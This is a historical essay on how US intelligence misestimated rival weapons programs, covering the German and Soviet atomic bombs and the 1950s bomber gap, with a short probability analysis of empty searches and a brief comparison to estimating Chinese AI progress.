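# Historical misestimates of rival weapons programs and their policy consequences

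## How governments estimate a rival's weapons, and how the estimates go wrong

Governments try to work out what weapons a rival has, what it is building and what it plans to do with them. They have often been badly wrong. American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programs in 2002. They underestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and for nearly two decades they failed to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons program. Officials now face a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI), because American policy depends partly on how close Chinese developers are to matching the best American models.

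A bomber or a missile takes years to design and build, so a government has to decide what to order, or what to give up in a treaty, by estimating the forces a rival will field years later. The rival meanwhile hides what it has. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran the estimates office of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, described this problem in a February 1961 briefing note on the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a long-range rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The note survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent's analysts knew the missile's range, propulsion and guidance reasonably well from watching Soviet tests, but they had only fragments of evidence about how many the Soviet Union had made and deployed. Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them anyway because they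 thought the missile was too dangerous for American planners to go without estimates.

### The National Intelligence Estimate

Those numbers went into a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. General Walter Bedell Smith, then Director of Central Intelligence, introduced the NIE in the autumn of 1950. He set up an Office of National Estimates, whose board of senior professors, officers and intelligence veterans had no administrative duties and spent their days on the drafts. Representatives of the State Department and the armed services argued over each draft, and the heads of the agencies then reviewed it. The Director had the final say on the findings, but any of the other intelligence chiefs could record a dissent in a footnote.

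For most of the 1950s the CIA had little military expertise. Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, that the Army, Navy and Air Force supplied most of the figures on their Soviet counterparts, which CIA drafters then modified. The services also wrote many of the dissenting footnotes. In February 1960, for instance, the agencies judged that the Soviet Union wanted enough long-range missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The chief of Air Force intelligence disagreed, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to dictate to the United States or destroy it. According to Garthoff, this dissent reappeared in most National Intelligence Estimates on the subject for the next thirty years.

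Footnotes record only the disagreements that the agencies know they have. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that an NIE of March 1951 called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed fixed meanings, with "probable" standing for roughly 75 percent and "almost certain" for roughly 93 percent, but so many colleagues ignored or resisted the scheme that he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

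The job now falls to the National Intelligence Council, which reports to the Director of National Intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Council produces NIEs "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 guide for members of Congress, describes the same sequence as before: terms of reference, draft, negotiation among the agencies and approval by their heads. Dissents have become easier to find in at least some cases. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes an NIE in which the differing views appear in the main text.

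The Council has never had much protection from the officials it serves, because the Director can dismiss its members at will. Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* recounts that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director, moved the Council into her own headquarters, that several of its senior staff reportedly left in June 2026, and that the Senate confirmed a new Director, Jay Clayton, the following month.

An NIE covers only the foreign side. Comparing the rival's forces with American ones is a separate exercise, called a net assessment, so an NIE can mislead readers who want to know how a war would go. Before the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service, intelligence assessments (none of them an NIE) predicted at least six months of fighting and heavy casualties, and several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war lasted days. A former Senate staff member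 later complained that nobody had told the intelligence committee about American capabilities such as stealth aircraft. So when politicians speak of a weapons "gap", they or their advisers have usually made the comparison themselves, using an estimate of the rival's forces and their own side's plans.

### Stock, rate, future force and intention

Analysts may try to estimate four things about a rival's weapons: the present stock, the rate of production, the size of the force at some future date, and the rival's intention, meaning what it has decided to build and why. Intention differs from capability, which is what the rival could build. Uncertainty usually grows in the order listed, because each estimate carries over the errors of the one before it and adds new ones.

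In an invented case, photographs of a rival's airfields show 20 bombers, and analysts trust the count to within two. From the floor space and shifts at the rival's only factory, they estimate that it builds between two and four bombers a month. At that rate, the rival will have about 140 to 260 bombers in five years. The current count is uncertain by a tenth, but the forecast is uncertain by nearly a third, and it holds only if the rival doesn't change its production plans. The rival may end up with about 40 bombers if it closes the factory after a year, or 500 if it immediately opens a second one of the same size.

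Kent illustrated the point with an airfield. A briefing officer reports as fact that aerial photographs show a new field with a 10,000-foot runway. He then judges that the field is "almost certainly" military, since only military aircraft are parked there. Kent puts the evidence for this at about 90 percent of the way to proof, and somebody does know the answer. Finally, the officer says that the other country will probably lengthen the runway and use the field as a base for its strategic aircraft. He has almost no evidence for this, and perhaps no one alive knows whether it is true, because the other government may not have decided yet. Better spying would help establish whether the field is military, but it would not help much in predicting the runway's future if nobody has decided it.

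Existing forces can also be hard to count. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his armed forces numbered 3,624,000 men. The figure in the current NIE was 4,325,000. The CIA pressed the American services to justify their figures in detail, and in many cases they could not. By May the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". Garthoff shows that earlier estimates were worse. Soviet strength rose from under four million to nearly six million between 1948 and 1953, then fell back to about four million by the late 1950s, while American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. An estimate that hardly changes from year to year can seem reliable even though nobody has checked it again.

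An estimate also depends on what the analysts count. The NIEs on Soviet ICBMs counted launchers, the sites from which a crew can fire a missile, and left out missiles in reserve or on their way from the factory.

Even a good view of a rival's weapons may not be enough to judge its intentions. Kent (1964) recalled in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that US intelligence agencies hurried out a special estimate in September 1962 because Soviet military supplies were arriving in Cuba at a sharply rising rate. The agencies could see the build-up but wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not put strategic weapons on the island. Within a month, American spy planes had photographed the missile sites.

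### Where the errors come from

In 2005 the CIA's school for analysts compiled a list of common mistakes from the agency's own critiques of past intelligence failures. The list appears in the CIA's *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense of SNIE 85-3-62*. Two of the mistakes, mirror-imaging and falling for deception, recur in the history of weapons estimates, as do worst-case estimating and institutional interest. Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival will act as one's own side would in its place. A worst-case estimate describes the most dangerous plausible state of affairs, which may be far from the most likely one. Deception includes hiding real weapons and pretending to have ones that don't exist. Institutional interest is an organization's stake in the answer, as when an air force's budget depends on its own estimate of the size of the enemy's air force.

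Garthoff's best example of mirror-imaging concerns missiles that could reach Europe and parts of Asia but not America. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for these missiles, but by 1964 it had 709. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging more than poor information for the error. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and thought of the rest as "peripheral", but the shorter-range missiles mattered to Soviet planners because NATO armies and American nuclear bases were close by. As late as October 1963, an NIE admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking had fallen behind. Mirror-imaging also led to overestimates. In the 1950s the agencies tended to expect too many Soviet intercontinental weapons because those were what Americans would have built.

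Worst-case estimating was closer to a deliberate policy. Garthoff reports that analysts hedged toward the most plausible worst case because they thought too low an estimate could bring defeat, while too high an estimate would bring only some extra insurance. This reasoning has some merit, but the officials who answer for the budget and the risk should decide how much insurance to buy, and they need to know the most likely case as well as the worst one. If analysts add a safety margin without saying so and planners then add their own, the government unknowingly pays for both.

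The insurance analogy also assumes that buying more cover does not make a fire more likely. Garthoff notes that, with rare exceptions, the estimators treated Soviet plans as something fixed that they had to discover. They hardly considered that those plans might partly be a response to American forces, and so to the American estimates used to justify those forces. To the extent that they were, an overestimate could help bring about the threat it described.

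Institutional interest is a plausible source of error in estimates, but it is hard to prove in any one case. The Congressional Research Service accepts that agency perspectives can shape an NIE, particularly when the threat has implications for the size and makeup of American forces. Yet the inflated troop figures of 1960 have a fairly innocent explanation. Air Force analysts had concentrated on counting aircraft and Navy analysts on counting ships, and neither had paid much attention to personnel numbers. An estimate that suits the service that produced it should be checked, but the fit is only weak evidence of bad faith.

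### What an empty search is worth

Concealment creates a problem of its own, which is how to read a search that finds nothing. The answer depends on how likely the search was to find something, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the rival has a large hidden program. Let *d* be the chance that the search would find the program if it existed. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty in two ways. Either the program exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no program, which has probability 1 − *p*. After an empty search, the chance that the program exists is the first of these divided by the sum of the two:

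*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose analysts are initially 80 percent sure that a program exists, so *p* = 0.8, and then search for it and find nothing. If the search was weak, with *d* = 0.2, the probability that the program exists falls only to 0.64 / 0.84, or about 0.76. If the search was thorough, with *d* = 0.95, the probability falls to 0.04 / 0.24, or about 0.17, and the analysts should now think the program unlikely. Reporting only that the search found nothing does not show which of these conclusions is justified.

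Most of the argument is therefore about *d*, which is itself an estimate. If satellites have photographed 30 percent of the places where a program might be, and analysts would recognize it two times in three, then *d* is 0.2. Repeating the search helps only if it can find what the first search would have missed. Ten independent searches at *d* = 0.2 lower the probability that a program exists from 0.8 to about 0.3, but ten passes over the same 30 percent of the country may leave it near 0.76. Deception works by lowering *d*, so analysts who believe that a rival hides things well are right to be less reassured when they find nothing. American estimators reasoned this way about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. According to the CIA history, they refused to conclude from the lack of firm evidence that no missiles had been deployed.

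The formula limits that reasoning. Since 1 − *d* can never be more than 1, an empty search can never make the program more likely than it was before. An analyst who finds nothing may conclude that any program must be well hidden, but he can't treat the empty search as further evidence that one exists.

At a probability of 0.17, whether a government should build a defense depends on what it costs and how large a loss it would prevent. A defense that costs one unit is worth buying if it would prevent a loss of ten, but not if it would prevent a loss of only three. A government that arms against an absent threat wastes money and can push its rival into building the forces it feared. If it relaxes when the threat is real, it may discover its mistake with little time left to catch up. A government considering whether to hold back its own AI development faces the same two risks.

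## The German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1939 to 1950

Within a decade, American officials overestimated Germany's atomic bomb program and underestimated the Soviet Union's. They raced to build a bomb before Germany did, although Germany was not building one. The Soviet Union then tested a bomb almost four years before the date they thought most likely.

### The supposed German lead

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron splits in two and releases energy. If the nucleus also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which causes an explosion if it is fast enough. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré physicist, explained this to President Franklin Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939, signed by Albert Einstein, and warned that German research had already begun. The American government did little for two years.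 *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) cites an estimate that it had spent only about $300,000 on fission by November 1941. American scientists meanwhile thought the Germans were between six months and three years ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the physicists in charge of the American work, did not see "how we can catch up with the Germans" unless they had missed something or military action slowed them down.

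Some of the evidence came from Germany. Americans who came home in the summer of 1939 described a large team in Berlin trying to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, reached the United States in January 1940. He reported that the Germans had forced him out and that practically everyone in the country who knew any atomic physics was now going in and out of his institute. In September 1941 Szilard heard a false report, passed along by at least two people, that the Germans had a chain reaction running.

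Germany also seemed to have the means. It controlled a uranium mine in Czechoslovakia, Congolese ore captured in Belgium, and Europe's only working heavy-water plant, in Norway. Heavy water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission in a reactor. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, probably the best theoretical physicist still working in the country. Heisenberg had toured American universities in the summer of 1939, turned down every job his friends offered him, and gone home. Most of those friends concluded that he would do whatever his country asked of him in the coming war.

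Most of these facts were true. They showed that Germany could do the research and was doing it, but not that its government had decided to build the factories a bomb requires. In June 1942 it decided not to build them, two months before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to build an American bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put the German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They argue that Germany never started a bomb program, rather than starting one that failed. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, agrees that there was no industrial effort but thinks the physicists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree about the physicists, who in their view never worked out how a bomb would function. They estimate that Germany might have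 had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940.

### What the Alsos mission found

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence in 1943, and a team of soldiers and scientists called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would take at least ten years. They had done no atomic research for Germany, so this was only an informed guess. The first good evidence came from Strasbourg in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, the German physicists captured there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

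That was 29 months after the German decision. Alsos went on to arrest scientists and collect some 400 secret reports, but it found no trace of even the first stages of a bomb. Yet the belief that Germany was close to a bomb has persisted. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an article in the CIA's journal, Steury (2005) remarks in passing that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him.

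In *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, Watson (2018) claims that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that there would be no German bomb, but let the Americans continue their work without telling them. Watson was presenting his own book, and the article doesn't give enough support for the claim. If he is right, part of the Allies' problem was a failure to share what they knew.

Goudsmit's finding did not stop the project, which by then had other purposes. Two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had signed *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for atomic work. They agreed that a finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and that their countries would go on developing atomic weapons together after Japan's defeat. They rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the work in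 order to bring it under international control. They also wanted to investigate the activities of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who feared an arms race between East and West.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Once it was clear that the Germans had given up on the bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren calls him in *Retrospective* the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Colleagues who shared his doubts told him they were staying to see whether the theory worked, or because the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists were content to let others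 decide what to do with their work.

### Was the Manhattan Project a mistaken sprint?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl count the Manhattan Project among history's "mistaken sprints." They argue that there was no German bomb to deter and that the project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944. They also argue that it brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, including Soviet ones, because Soviet spies could steal the results. Yet they accept that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. They mainly fault the intelligence, and they think better information about Germany could have reduced the need for the project.

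In 1942, nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb. A Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so much worse than the loss of $2 billion that even a small chance of one justified the cost of the Manhattan Project.

It is less clear what better intelligence would have changed. It might have mattered a lot in the summer of 1942, when the American work was still laboratory research and the Army had not begun construction. But a spy's report that Germany had decided against building a bomb would have contradicted what physicists believed about Heisenberg, and Germany could have reversed the decision. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce its first bombs, so a revived German project would probably have taken at least as long. An Allied government might therefore have risked waiting if it had reliable sources inside Germany, but not if it depended on Szilard's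 rumors. By the time Alsos delivered reliable evidence, the United States had built most of the factories and could use the bomb against Japan. Belfield and Ruhl's argument is therefore strongest for a short period in 1942, when the Allies were least likely to learn the truth.

### "The most probable date"

American officials felt less urgency about the Soviet program than they had about the German one. After the war the government dismantled much of Groves's intelligence organization, and Houghton found that government leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to build another. Groves predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

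The intelligence agencies came closer. The best-known of their forecasts went to Truman in July 1948, in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). Steury has traced the series from the first estimate to the last:

| Date of estimate | When the first Soviet bomb would come |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| December 1947 | "doubtful" before 1953, and "almost certain" not before 1951 |
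| July 1948 | "remotely possible" by mid-1950, but "the most probable date" is mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | no change from 1948 |

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury observes that the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate the longer the analysts worked on them. That October, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". Declassified records edited by Burr (2009) show that the committee's chairman then read out the mid-1953 date. Hillenkoetter was measuring from mid-1950, which was still ten months late. This was a poor defense because the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date.

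### Why the forecasts were late

The analysts started with the supply of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. In June 1947 the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground.

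They also had evidence that this was too low. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. In mid-1947 a source at the plant produced papers showing that three railcars of calcium were bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were processing uranium.

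That much calcium could yield 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts thought this meant two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, according to Popp and colleagues, and the plutonium bomb of 1945 used 6.3 kilograms. Running steadily, the two reactors would have made enough for a bomb about every 17 days. But at 60 tons a month the estimated Soviet uranium would have run out in less than four years, so the analysts decided that a project of this size was impossible. They trusted the geological estimate over the freight records, but the estimate was wrong. Soviet miners had been working uranium deposits in the Urals since at least 1946, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence of them.

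The analysts then worked out a date from the American timetable. They believed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942, 31 months before the first American bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit". This was mirror-imaging, and it left out Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, could read the official American account published in 1945, and had help from spies.

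In 1948 the CIA admitted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium supplies. It raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile for 1955 but kept the same date for the first bomb. If a uranium shortage was delaying that bomb, the CIA should have moved the date earlier too.

Another clue pointed to the wrong kind of reactor. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in July 1949 that the United States had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program, which could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. There were not even "low grade rumors" of the pure graphite needed for the other main design. But the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet program, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker. Arneson sensibly wrote that nobody could dismiss a graphite reactor, and he kept mid-1950 as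 the earliest date for a bomb, partly because the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

The CIA maintained until at least July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. By then the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Soviets secrets from Los Alamos. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Subtracting two years from the mid-1953 forecast gives mid-1951, which is still later than the first Soviet test in August 1949, so spying explains only part of the error.

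Many Americans also thought the Soviet Union was backward. Groves doubted that its industry could support such a project, and Truman wondered aloud how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Houghton argues that intelligence of this kind rests on a country's general scientific reputation. On that basis, Germany looked well ahead and the Soviet Union well behind. It is harder to show that contempt for Soviet science misled the CIA's own analysts, because their written reasons concerned ore and equipment. Such contempt might still help to explain why they set the calcium evidence aside. Their office also gave the subject little attention, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

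### How air sampling caught the test

The Air Force had been looking for a test regardless of the forecasts. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, had told the air arm to find ways of detecting foreign atomic explosions. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were making routine flights with filters that trapped radioactive dust. On 3 September one of them flew from Japan to Alaska, and a Geiger counter picked up radioactivity on its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

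The CIA's *Report of Surveillance* to Truman allowed for several explanations, including a volcano and gases blown from an American plutonium plant. More flights collected more dust, British aircraft sampled the same air north of Scotland, and the Navy tested rainwater. An atomic explosion creates many radioactive substances at once, and they decay at different known rates, so chemists can tell the age of the debris from the proportions that remain. Los Alamos estimated that the debris was a month old or less. Meteorologists traced the winds backward and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August. On 20 September, the CIA issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

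### After the surprise

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash program. He also asked for a review of American strategy, which became NSC-68, an April 1950 paper that called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr says the Soviet test helped prompt the paper. The test would have had much of this effect even if the CIA had predicted it correctly, since the American monopoly would still have ended. But because the forecast was wrong, Truman had only four months between announcing the test and deciding on the hydrogen bomb.

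The estimators faced consequences for their mistake. At the October hearing one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate", and Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". The CIA broke up the responsible office in late 1950. The office had also failed to foresee the Korean War, but Steury writes that critics put the missed bomb first among its specific failures. In October 1949, within weeks of the test, Air Force intelligence made the opposite error and judged that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of bombs it could deliver.

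The surprise of 1949 may have led analysts to raise their later figures, but this is an inference. Garthoff's account of worst-case estimating fits the events, but he was writing as a historian decades later. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the high bomber estimates of the mid-1950s to a more immediate cause, a Soviet deception at an air show. The caution also predated the surprise. In July 1949, eight weeks before the test, Arneson noted that military planners "place a premium on being safe" and so assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

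## The bomber gap, 1954 to 1957

In 1954, five years after the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence agencies began to worry about the aircraft that might carry Soviet bombs to the United States. They worried most about a four-engine jet they called the Bison, which seemed to be a response to the new American B-52. By January 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Bisons in service by the middle of 1960, but it built fewer than 100. Americans came to call the supposed Soviet lead the bomber gap.

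### Counting bombers over Moscow

Westerners could seldom get near a Soviet air base, but the Soviet government flew its newest aircraft over Moscow on public holidays. American air attachés, the embassy officers who followed Soviet aviation, counted the aircraft at these flyovers and their rehearsals. In May 1954 they saw a single Bison bomber, and analysts in Washington were not greatly alarmed. According to the CIA's *Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a National Intelligence Estimate from that year forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959.

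In April 1955 the attachés saw as many as ten Bisons flying together in rehearsals for May Day. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper for the president's National Security Council, contains the Air Force's first calculations. The Air Force reasoned that if ten were in the air at once, at least 17 must exist. To have built 17 by April, the factory must have started production in August 1954, about a year earlier than the analysts had expected. The Air Force projected that there would be 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when the factory would be producing 13 a month.

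The next shock came on 13 July 1955, the Soviet Aviation Day. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, in which the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The Air Force again assumed that about twice as many existed as had flown past, which would make 56. (Kaplan also has the attachés seeing 12 to 20 Bisons in April 1954. He has probably misdated the rehearsals of 1955, since the briefing records only one Bison the year before.)

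According to a popular story, the 28 aircraft were the same few circling back. In the CIA's version, ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations and were mistaken for at least 20. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers, some of another type, passing six times. Kaplan treats the story as a guess that some analysts made years later, and writes that nobody has confirmed it.

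The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) gives some indirect support to the claim that the same Bisons flew past more than once at the July 1955 display. In this estimate, the agencies examined whether the Soviet Union was deceiving them. They could establish at most 22 Bisons beyond any possibility of a hoax, the number observers had seen in the air together in April 1956. The July 1955 count would have proved 28 if they had trusted it, so they apparently doubted that its three formations contained different planes. The display was not necessarily a trick, though, because the attachés may have miscounted, or the pilots may have circled simply to make the show longer.

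The agencies themselves thought a hoax unlikely. The Soviet Union had passed up easy ways to make its bomber force look bigger, and it had let the Americans get evidence that lowered their count of Soviet bombers.

### From a factory floor to 500 bombers

To forecast the size of the Soviet bomber force in 1960, the Air Force needed a production rate, and an air show could reveal at best how many Bisons existed that day. Every Bison came from one factory, the Fili plant in Moscow. Americans could not go inside, but they could hear the new bombers take off and often see them. Each bomber flew to a nearby air base and never came back, so every takeoff meant a newly built plane.

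The analysts also wanted to know how many planes the factory could build once it was running well. German aircraft had photographed the plant during the Second World War, and from those pictures the analysts worked out its floor space. The attachés reported any new annexes. The Air Force then made several assumptions, which Kaplan lists:

- The managers used the floor space as efficiently as possible.
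- Output rose along a "learning curve", a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how much faster a factory works as it gains experience.
- The plant ran two shifts.
- Once the plant reached its peak, the Soviet Union would open a second one.

On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Nobody had seen the second plant. The estimate assumed that the Soviets would use the building as efficiently as a well-run American company and that their government wanted as many bombers as possible.

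American officials had another reason to expect 500. They believed that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to be able to destroy a long list of military bases and cities in the United States, and American targeting studies indicated that this would take about 500 bombers. Kaplan argues that the analysts trusted this belief more than anything they knew about the factory. The factory calculation seemed to confirm the figure, but it was not an independent test, because it had so many adjustable assumptions that it could have produced a much larger or smaller number.

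The agencies were fairly open about this in their secret papers. *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations*, a CIA NIE of March 1956, called the evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". The agencies had therefore relied partly on their own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and they could not say with confidence that the forecast would come true. In the deception estimate a year later, they wrote that even if they had the current number of bombers wrong, the effect on their forecast for 1960 would be slight.

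By the intelligence agencies' own account, the size of the bomber force they expected the Soviet Union to have in 1960 depended mainly on what they thought the country needed. This makes it hard to blame the forecast on the air show, although the sightings of 1955 did persuade the agencies that Soviet production had started early, and their forecasts rose steeply afterwards.

The forecasts also covered the Bear, a Soviet heavy bomber with propellers.

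| Date of forecast | Soviet heavy bombers expected |
|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| April 1955 (Air Force) | 247 Bisons built by the end of 1957 |
| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 400 to 600 bombers and tankers in 1960 |
| 1958 | 100 to 200 bombers and tankers in 1960 |
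| What the Soviet Union had | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, and about 100 Bears in service |

Kaplan gives the 1956 forecast as 500 bombers, which matches the number of Bisons alone in the January 1957 estimate. He adds that the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. That was not far from the agencies' joint forecast in March 1956, which expected the Soviet Union to build about 700 Bisons by mid-1959 and have 400 of them in service. The 1954 forecast, which analysts made after seeing one plane, was much more accurate than any of the next three.

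### The tail numbers

Ed Proctor, an economist who ran the part of the CIA that studied the Soviet economy, did the most to undermine the forecast. The armed services did most military analysis at the time, but Proctor was entitled to the bomber data because he had taken on the job of estimating Soviet military spending. His staff already knew how to read the serial numbers on Soviet manufactured goods, which can show when a factory made them. Bombers had serial numbers painted on their tails, and the attachés had photographed some of these at Fili with long lenses.

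The Air Force assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. That figure was consistent with its other assumptions about floor space, shifts and learning, and a much smaller one would have contradicted them all. According to Kaplan, Proctor's analysts found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant was building Bisons in batches of five and skipping the next five numbers after each batch.

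The strength of this argument depends on how many planes the attachés had photographed. If the batches contained ten planes, half of all Bisons would have a last digit from 5 to 9. The chance that ten independent random sightings would all show lower digits would then be one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Ten different planes would be stronger evidence, because each low number seen leaves fewer to find. If the plant had built 30 Bisons in three full batches of ten, the chance of picking ten different planes at random and finding only low digits would be about 1 in 10,000.

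The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew. This objection was reasonable, and the method from the first section can test it. Suppose an Air Force analyst is initially 90 percent sure that the batches contain ten planes, and thinks the only alternative is five. After three independent sightings of low digits, he should still be about 53 percent sure. That falls to 22 percent after five sightings and to less than 1 percent after ten. The Air Force could therefore reasonably keep its estimate after three or four photographs, but would have needed extraordinary confidence to keep it after ten.

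It would have done better to question whether the sightings were independent, since ten photographs of the same plane provide no more evidence than one. If the factory had sent the second half of each batch away by night or to another airfield, daytime photographs would have shown only low digits, however many were taken.

Proctor's analysts had a second set of markings that helped to answer this, because they showed when the factory had made each plane. About as much time separated planes 22 and 24 as separated planes 24 and 31. That fits batches of five, in which 31 comes two planes after 24, just as 24 comes two planes after 22. In batches of ten, 31 would come seven planes after 24. The factory therefore had not had time to build the missing planes, so they were not hidden somewhere. The dates were also essential because batch size alone does not determine the rate of production. A plant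 that builds in fives can match one that builds in tens by completing its batches twice as fast.

If the batches contained only five planes, Fili was building about half as many Bisons as the Air Force thought. Proctor's staff inferred that the plant was running below capacity, probably without a second shift, and that no second plant was on the way. They had more trouble explaining the air show, and suggested that it had been a fluke or that the Soviet Union had flown every Bison it owned.

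By 1957 some of the staff who drafted the National Intelligence Estimates agreed with Proctor's economists. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, hesitated because the Air Force supplied all the data and the economists had never studied aircraft before. Army intelligence sided with the CIA, but the Army and the Air Force were competing for the same defense budget, so a suspicious reader could discount the Army's view as easily as the Air Force's. The tail numbers were more useful than either service's view because anyone could check them.

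### How the forecast came down

The agencies corrected their count of existing bombers well before they corrected the forecast. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made its first five flights over the Soviet Union. The Air Force was then claiming that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that photo interpreters had finished their first study of the film by the end of August, and that the study disproved the claim.

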